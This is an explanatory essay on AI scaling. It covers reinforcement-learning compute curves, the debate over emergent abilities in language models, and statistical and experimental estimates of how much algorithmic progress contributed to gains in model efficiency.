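The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed it closely. A larger mixture-of-experts model also stayed on its curve when they extended training from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. These extrapolations are much shorter than OpenAI's, which covered a factor of 10,000, and they predict the rest of a run from its beginning, whereas OpenAI predicted a large model's results from those of small ones.

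The fitted curves separate changes that raise the ceiling from changes that mainly help the model approach it faster.

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
| A different formula for turning scores into adjustments | Higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Ceiling rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Longer answers or larger batches of problems | Higher ceiling, but slower progress at first |
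| A larger model | Much higher ceiling; it passes the smaller model with a sixth of the compute |
| Generating answers and training at the same time | Faster progress, nearly the same ceiling |
| Different ways of averaging and normalising scores | Mostly faster progress |

More precise arithmetic, an incremental change, raised the ceiling by nine percentage points, but its value depended on the rest of the method. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices and then undid them one at a time, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in speed. The combined method uses only existing techniques, but it outperformed four methods that other developers had published. This is good evidence that careful refinement can produce substantial gains after a discovery such as reasoning training.

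The experiments also show that small tests can mislead. Small batches and short answers did better early on but fell behind as compute increased, so a developer who compared the options only with little compute would have chosen the ones that did worse at scale.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test how to divide the compute within a run. They varied the number of problems in each batch, attempts at each problem and training steps. The best number of attempts rose with the budget and then levelled off. In one set of runs it levelled off at 512, although the researchers tried up to 2,048. Extra attempts made the model more reliable on easy problems and helped it find rare successes on hard ones. The point at which the best number levelled off depended on the base model and the problems, so developers cannot simply copy that number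 from one project to another.

Forecasts also become less reliable outside the subject of the training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, fitted curves to its scores, and then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The forecasts held up well in mathematics but less well in coding and planning. The researchers also compared the S-shaped curve, which has a ceiling, with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which does not. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After step 200, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Early results were therefore not enough to show whether a ceiling was near.

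The same experiments provide evidence on the objection that reasoning training only makes existing abilities more reliable. When each model had 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model again solved more problems than the trained model on many tests, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task where the base model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. More reinforcement learning can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves in practice, though the model may have become more likely to use a strategy it previously used very rarely, rather than learned a new one.

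### From lower loss to useful work

Loss is easier to forecast than most results that users care about. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces part of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. It chooses correctly if the other three options have 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if one of them has 40%. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. Other scores can jump while loss falls smoothly, which makes them even harder to extrapolate.

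On open-ended tasks, ten extra points may be easy to gain at one level and very hard at another. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) addresses this by converting scores into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their results against one another. Making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best one adds 400 Elo points. Researchers can compare that figure with the gain from spending the same compute on one longer attempt. The conversion gives scores a consistent meaning, but it does not measure how valuable the work is.

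All these forecasts also assume that the method stays the same. Even a perfect curve for GPT-4o's pre-training would not have shown how far reasoning training could raise mathematics scores. Improvements to pre-training can shift a curve too. Meta says its Muse Spark model can match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta had spent nine months changing the network design, the learning process and the selection of data. By Meta's figure, a scaling law for the old method would have overstated the compute required more than tenfold.

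## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

Loss falls smoothly as language models grow, but some skills seem to appear suddenly at a particular size. These apparent jumps are the strongest objection to the idea that scaling brings steady, predictable gains. GPT-3's arithmetic is the best-known example. Brown and colleagues tested all eight sizes of GPT-3, with 50 to 100 worked examples in each prompt. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. In the word puzzles, the model had to recover a word from its rotated letters, such as "inevitably" from "lyinevitab".

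| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Word puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4.6 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.5 | 9.3 |
| 760 million | 3.5 | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 16.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 21.9 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 27.7 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 37.9 |

Scores on the word puzzles rose fairly steadily, while scores on addition jumped. Memorisation explains little of that jump, because a search of the training text found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit addition problems. The model's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also suggest that it was calculating.

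However, the choice of model sizes makes the jump look sharper. The last step is a thirteenfold increase, larger than the three steps from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters combined. Testing models of intermediate size would have shown how steep the rise was.

### A catalogue of emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Performance stays near random guessing (about zero on addition, 25% on questions with four options) up to some scale, then rises well above it.

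| Ability | Model family | Parameters when it appeared | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| MMLU, questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Truthful answers to questions chosen to mislead GPT-3 | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
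| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

The size at which an ability appears depends on the model as well as the task. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. Wei and colleagues noted that better training text could make an ability appear in a smaller model.

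"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" considers whether sudden jumps could result from how tests are scored, since a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide gradual improvement. On six tasks with sudden jumps, the loss on the correct answers was already falling as models grew, even among models that still scored near chance. But the paper argues that scoring is at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on many classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a category.

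### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose that an answer has *L* tokens, and that the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, then:

probability of a perfect answer = p^L

Real errors are not fully independent, but the formula gives a useful approximation. For an answer of ten tokens, it gives these results:

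| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on whole answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

When a model's accuracy per token rises from 0.50 to 0.80, it gets only about one ten-token answer in nine completely right. At 0.99, it gets about nine in ten right. The skill would therefore seem to appear rather suddenly to a researcher who counts perfect answers, even though counting wrong tokens would show steady improvement. Small tests exaggerate the effect. At 0.50, the model gives about one perfect answer in 1,000, so it would usually score zero on a test of 100 problems.

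Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. It reports that over 92% of the emergent abilities on a hand-made list appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model's top choice is correct. The 92% would be stronger evidence if the paper compared it with the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those measures.

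The team also deliberately created apparent emergence in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of it. One family of small networks compressed and reconstructed photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a strict cutoff jumped. In another test, Transformers identified handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose smoothly, but the share of sequences identified entirely correctly jumped.

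Scoring alone can therefore produce a jump, but it may not explain every reported one. Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some abilities might really emerge.

### Jumps on smooth measures

For many purposes, an answer is useful only if all of it is right. If the correct sum is 4,237, an answer of 9,237 has only one wrong digit but is off by 5,000. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure people care about is often all-or-nothing. A jump in such a measure matters to users even if accuracy per token improved smoothly.

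Some jumps also remain when researchers use a smooth measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of their 12 datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and maths word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, a smooth measure, the probability the models gave to the correct answer, began to improve at the same loss as accuracy.

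The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, gave a less clear result. Lower scores are better, and Schaeffer and colleagues had used the measure to make jumps in LaMDA's results disappear. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the score began to fall before the models reached the threshold. But a model can lower its Brier score without learning anything about the questions. With four options, a model averages 1.5 if it puts all its confidence in one at random, but scores 0.75 if it gives each 25%. Some of the smooth improvement may therefore come from less overconfidence rather than more knowledge.

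In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for abrupt changes inside the public Pythia models, which have copies saved throughout training. One task was to continue a repeating sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. At the same point, parts of the network that had spread their attention almost evenly over the text became selective. One part attended to the preceding token, and another, called an induction head, found an earlier occurrence of the current token and copied what had followed it.

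The team tested whether these attention patterns caused the improvement by inserting up to 16 of them from the copy of the model saved just after the jump into the copy saved just before it. This recovered most of the gain. This is unusually direct evidence, although the largest model had only 410 million parameters and the tasks were simple.

An even simpler experiment suggests how a model can gain skills suddenly while its loss falls smoothly. A one-layer Transformer had to predict 16 binary digits, each depending on three of 16 input digits. Its loss stayed flat for long periods, then dropped sharply each time the model learned which inputs determined another output. A language model learns far more patterns than this, so its average loss can fall smoothly if it learns them at different times.

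Grokking is a more extreme example of abrupt learning. A network memorises its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones, then learns the general rule after much more training. Du and colleagues suggest that their thresholds may be related to grokking, although language models do not usually fit their whole pre-training text so closely. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports simultaneous jumps in several smooth measures, including word length and vocabulary.

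### The role of chance

A skill can also appear at different model sizes in different runs of the same method. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small Transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the random seed, which determines the network's starting values and the order of its training examples.

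At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that did well and another that did badly. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped once successful runs became the majority. The two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of perfect answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them.

Suppose a small model has a 10% chance of learning a skill, a medium one 50% and a large one 90%. A company that trains one model of each size has about a 40% chance of finding the skill in the medium and large models but not the small one, and the same chance of finding it only in the large model. Either result would look like a sharp threshold, even though the probability of learning the skill rises steadily with model size.

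Some abilities do require a minimum model size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a Transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, the smallest models to succeed had three layers, but only larger models succeeded in most runs. A skill can therefore become common at a size well above the smallest at which a network can learn it.

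Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they reset the last layers of two small models from Alibaba and retrained each one 80 times, with different random seeds, on news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, some versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. All versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better. The versions near zero had failed to learn the answer format, so this split is better evidence about whether a model can follow a format than about what it knows.

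Baherwani and colleagues found similar variation in ordinary pre-training. All ten Pythia models with 160 million parameters learned the repetition task, as did all ten with 410 million, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. Brown and colleagues reported only one GPT-3 model of each size, so chance may have influenced the size at which arithmetic appeared.

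### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Developers who know Du and colleagues' threshold, the loss at which a skill appears, can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute a model will need to reach it. But someone must first train a model that crosses the threshold, and a figure such as 2.2 applies only to a particular training text and tokenizer.

Snell and colleagues found a way to estimate the threshold before any model reaches it:

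1. They took partly trained models that still scored at chance on a task when given a few examples in the prompt.
2. They fine-tuned these models on different amounts of data for that task. With more data, the skill appeared in weaker models.
3. They fitted a curve to the loss at which the skill appeared for each amount of data.
4. They extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt.

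The curve had the form:

threshold loss = k × (log D)^α + C

*D* is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other constants come from the fit. On four standard tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the actual one. In some cases, the method correctly predicted the point of emergence using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

That is useful but limited warning, since GPT-3 used about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2. An error of 0.1 can also be large, because in the GPT-3 example from the scaling equation above, a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by only 0.08. And the method requires researchers to choose a task and collect examples of it, so it cannot reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test.

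### Sudden abilities without new methods

Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was the model's design or its training on next-token prediction, and suggested building a similarly large model that reads text in both directions. Scaling up later solved the problem without that change. The 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM used about as much compute as GPT-3, and performance rose well above chance in the 540-billion-parameter version, which used roughly ten times more.

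Some techniques improve a model only at large enough scale. Wei and colleagues report that asking a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only once training compute reached about 10^23 FLOP. In one study, fine-tuning on written instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved one with 68 billion. Another group soon made this kind of fine-tuning work in smaller models of a different design, so the threshold depended on the method.

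GPT-3's arithmetic improved abruptly as the models grew, though they all used the same method, so a sudden new ability is weak evidence of a new invention. This holds whether the jump came from how answers were scored, from chance or from an abrupt change inside the network. But such jumps also weaken the claim that scaling is predictable. A company can forecast its next model's loss accurately and still not know which new tasks the model will be able to do.

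## Statistical estimates of how much came from better methods

Scaling experiments vary the size and keep the method fixed, so researchers mostly estimate the value of changes in method from published models. They collect each model's training compute, release date and performance, and estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given performance fell. The size of that fall over a period is the compute-equivalent gain from everything that changed during it.

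In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), OpenAI's Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet's accuracy in image recognition took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. The required compute halved every 16 months, so efficiency rose 1.68-fold a year, the same rate as the 2020 estimate in Amodei's essay.

The estimate depends heavily on the level of performance chosen as the target, as it did for the Transformer's gain over the LSTM. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that a different target could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by a factor of about ten. They instead fitted one equation to many models at once, and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months.

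### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to text in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered over 400 models from about 200 papers and used the 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023, that came with enough information. They measured performance by loss on three standard collections of Wikipedia articles and newspaper text.

They started from the Chinchilla scaling equation and let every parameter and every token count for more as the years passed:

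loss = A / (N × n^t)^α + B / (D × d^t)^β

Here *t* is the number of years since the start, and *n* and *d* are the factors by which models' use of parameters and text improves each year. If *d* is 2, a model trained on a billion tokens with methods from two years after the start performs as well as one trained on 4 billion with the original methods. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of *n* × *d* each year.

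Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 6.1 months, and the median across versions was 7.5 months. They summarise this as roughly eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. A halving time of eight months means about a threefold gain each year, but the interval runs from a 1.5-fold to a 64-fold gain. In a preprint, they had given a narrower range of 5 to 14 months.

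If the compute needed halves every 7.5 months, the gain over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 is about 22,000-fold. The paper calls this a naive extrapolation, and its data contain no gain as large as 10,000-fold. The paper also tracks the compute that later models needed to match two particular earlier models, which halved every 12 months for one and every 17 months for the other. Over nine years, those rates would give gains of only about 600-fold and 90-fold. These estimates are also weak evidence, since each comes from a handful of models over a few years, but they show how much the 22,000-fold figure depends on the equation.

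Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for 42% of the combined growth and compute for 58%. If methods improved only 600-fold, their share falls to 32%.

The researchers also compared pairs of models, using Shapley values to divide the credit for the improvement among its causes. A cause's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the causes could have arrived.

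| Earlier model | Later model | More parameters and text | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 57% | 44% |
| LSTM, 2016 | Transformer, 2018 | 83% | 18% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 76% | 24% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

The last two rows agree with OpenAI's account of how little it changed between models, but this is partly because the equation assumes that methods improve at a steady rate. A short interval can therefore contain only a little progress, whatever researchers invented during it. Even the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer gets 18%, because the equation has no term for it.

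When the team added such a term, they estimated the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 9.6-fold, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. That is 23% of the total gain from methods on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a far larger gain, 352-fold, from their experiments. The team also tested for a lasting change in the pace of progress. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, the year of the Transformer, than before it, but splitting the data at other years showed little difference, and the data were too sparse to establish whether the pace had changed.

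### Unequal developers and uncertain compute

The equation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this assumption is false and can bias the estimate in either direction. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most text, the equation attributes some of the methods' effect to the text and underestimates progress in methods. If they instead train on less text because their methods keep them ahead, the equation overestimates that progress.

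The bias could be large. In Whitfill's simulations, a true improvement of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the correlation between methods and text was 0.5, and as 93% when it was −0.5. Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress may be too high. In experiments that held the method fixed, loss fell as the amount of text grew, with an exponent of about 0.37, but their fit gave about 0.04. If the fit underestimates the effect of text, it attributes too much of the improvement to methods. Whitfill's rough correction makes progress nine times slower, which would turn a halving every eight months into one every six years. He warns that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the sizes of the models in their data.

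A later study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), deals with part of this problem by giving each major developer its own term. It analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold. All of that gain came between the first of three periods (ending in September 2023) and the second (ending in June 2024), with none in the third. The differences between developers were larger, with Microsoft's models about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers. Even within one company, efficient models were typically 41 times as efficient as inefficient ones.

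Mertens and colleagues attribute nearly all of the improvement in the best models to compute. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which in their equation accounts for more than the entire improvement. But OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, and the study uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published a year after GPT-4.5's release, the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used 10^26 FLOP, compute would account for about two thirds of the improvement under the same equation. The finding that compute was the main factor is more certain than the size of its share, because it held when the researchers dropped all the models with outside estimates.

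### Estimates for newer models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of size and method more cleanly in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks into one score, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Then they used Meta's Llama families, each trained with one method at several sizes, to measure how much extra compute raises the score. They attributed the improvement that compute could not explain to better methods.

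The estimated gain from better methods was about sixfold a year, but it depends on the model family. It is fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1, and the intervals together run from 1 to 50. The leading models' scores rose by about 0.55 points a year, and better methods would have supplied about 0.3 points of that with no increase in compute. The plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5 points, so methods could account for anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths of the rise.

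Some estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of performance with the least compute so far. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median performance level, and 60-fold in an average weighted by the analyst's judgement. These figures measure how much less compute developers need to catch up with an earlier model, rather than how quickly the best models improve.

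*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), by Anson Ho, who led the two Epoch AI studies above, reviews this literature. The published estimates' error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Trends fitted to only a few models can give absurd results. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

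Ho finds a single comparison over a long period more convincing. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU. Ho infers a gain of two- to fivefold a year from the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models. Over the five years between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, that compounds to roughly 30- to 3,000-fold.

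| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200, as a forecast for the next year |
| Anson Ho's best guess | All training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

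Ho's guess is higher than the older estimates partly because it includes post-training, for which there is little public data. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and expects the number to change. Two narrower measures are lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 3.2-fold annual fall in the price of running open models at a fixed level of performance on graduate-level science questions, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Taken together, these estimates reasonably suggest a gain of several-fold a year. A tenfold gain is possible, but that figure depends more on judgement than on measurement.

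### The value of reasoning training

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training compute would have matched the gain from reasoning training. They fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores for OpenAI's models without reasoning training. They used the curve to estimate the compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, then divided this by the compute it had actually used. The gain was about ninefold on graduate-level science questions. Across several tests and pairs of models, including Anthropic's, it ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

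At a general rate of threefold a year, a tenfold gain equals about two years of progress in one step, which supports calling reasoning training a breakthrough. But part of the gain comes from letting the model write more before it answers. Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Splitting a tenfold gain evenly on a logarithmic scale leaves about threefold for the training. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, stresses that the developer pays for the training once, while users pay for the longer thinking every time they run the model.

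The tests also favour reasoning models, since most of the tests have short answers that are easy to check. Even so, only about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points.

### Better methods or better text

In all these studies, "methods" covers every gain that compute does not explain, including gains from better training text. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better text accounts for most of the recent gains. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design and training procedure as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's training text, much of it synthetic and aimed at the skills that benchmarks test.

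In the review for Epoch AI, Ho largely agrees. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, they should differ by a factor of about a million, yet their designs are not that different. Developers also spend heavily on text and training tasks. Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion.

Some of the apparent savings come from leaving out part of the compute. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. Counted alone, it looks more than 30 times as efficient, but it could not have been made without first training BERT.

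Millidge's argument applies less well to the 22,000-fold estimate, because Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict Wikipedia and newspaper text. Practice on exam questions should help little with that. Some later studies also found rapid progress after leaving out models trained to imitate larger ones. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that a few designs became more valuable as compute grew.

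If Millidge is right, much of the progress these studies attribute to algorithms came from years of collecting, filtering and writing text. That would support the case for iteration, since such work usually improves a model without changing how it learns.

### How many innovations a model contains

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

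| Innovation | Year | Compute for the published experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 FLOP |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP |
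| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP |

The experiments for the Transformer used about 1/7,500 of the compute that later trained GPT-3, while those for multi-token prediction used more than GPT-3's training run. The compute used to develop an innovation is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Among innovations that needed significant compute, however, the amount used rose about 2.5-fold a year.

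The research took more compute than papers report, because they seldom include failed attempts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments and other unreleased work using the rest.

Thirteen of the 36 entries are ways to do the same mathematics more efficiently, often by spreading it over many chips. These make large models affordable, but most would barely affect the results of a study that compares loss with FLOP. The length of the list also depends on what counts as an entry. Barnett lists multi-token prediction twice, for the original paper and for DeepSeek's version, and leaves out post-training and everything that closed laboratories kept secret.

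The list also does not give the value of each innovation, and the statistical studies cannot supply it. They estimate a residual, the improvement left over after accounting for compute, much as economists attribute growth that extra labour and capital do not explain to higher productivity. Suppose, for illustration, that 36 innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain. If all were equally valuable, each would contribute only a 1.32-fold gain. If the Transformer alone contributed a 352-fold gain, the other 35 would average 1.13-fold. The total is the same in both cases, as with the two imaginary laboratories described earlier, so researchers have to remove particular innovations and retrain the models to tell the cases apart.

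## Controlled experiments that separate old methods from new ones

Researchers can measure the value of an invention more directly by training models with and without it and changing nothing else. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT did this for methods from the period covered by the 22,000-fold estimate. They published their results in November 2025 and revised them for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, so the models were tiny and the main conclusion depends on extrapolation.

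### Reverting one component at a time

The ablations started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about 1/50,000 of GPT-3's size. In each one, the team replaced a single component with an older version and retuned the learning rate, which sets how large each training adjustment is. They then measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. This is an easy target, equivalent to guessing among about 200 equally likely tokens.

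| Newer component | What it replaced | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (keeping internal values in a workable range) before each layer's main step | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, which adapts the adjustment for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of the order of tokens | The 2017 Transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a formula applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
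| A simpler form of normalisation | The earlier form | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the learning rate | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency. The team also noticed that papers introducing a method usually report larger gains than other researchers find in later tests.

Weak comparisons are one reason new methods can look better than they are. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) showed this for learning algorithms in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. The inventors of several alternatives to AdamW had claimed that theirs trained models twice as fast. Many had compared them with AdamW at the settings used for GPT-3, but changing only the learning rate could make AdamW twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. When Wen and colleagues tuned every algorithm carefully, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.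 At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast.

Small gains also do not multiply as analysts often assume. Gundlach and colleagues built a Transformer with four old components at once. The separate ablations implied that it would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern version, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gave a factor of 2.7, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. Moving from an LSTM to the modern Transformer brought a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7.

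The team compares this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Ablations can therefore exaggerate how much each refinement contributed when researchers first adopted it.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues ran similar tests in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), using small GPT-style models of two sizes. The improvements they expected to work at any scale had a combined gain of up to 3.5. Those they expected to help mainly in large models made the smaller models worse and had little net effect on the larger ones. A laboratory that tested only small models might have rejected this second group.

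### The Transformer's growing lead

To see how the gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same web text. They assumed that even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the loss above that.

| Network | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with the four old components | 0.089 |
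| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

The two Transformers improve at almost the same rate as compute grows, so the four refinements together help about as much at one scale as at another. The LSTM improves more slowly and falls further behind.

The team extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for a typical leading model in 2023. At that budget, it estimated the following gains:

| Change | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
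|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance of size and text to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes together make up the 88% cited earlier. The first version of the paper put the total at 6,930, and that figure still appears in the abstract on the conference's website. The 22,000 figure is 6.5 times the revised total. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better text, better tokenizers, untested inventions or an error in the exponents could explain the gap.

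The budget, taken from a trend through many notable models, is also modest for 2023. GPT-3 had used over 20 times as much in 2020. If the curves hold at larger budgets, the Transformer's gain was even larger for the biggest models.
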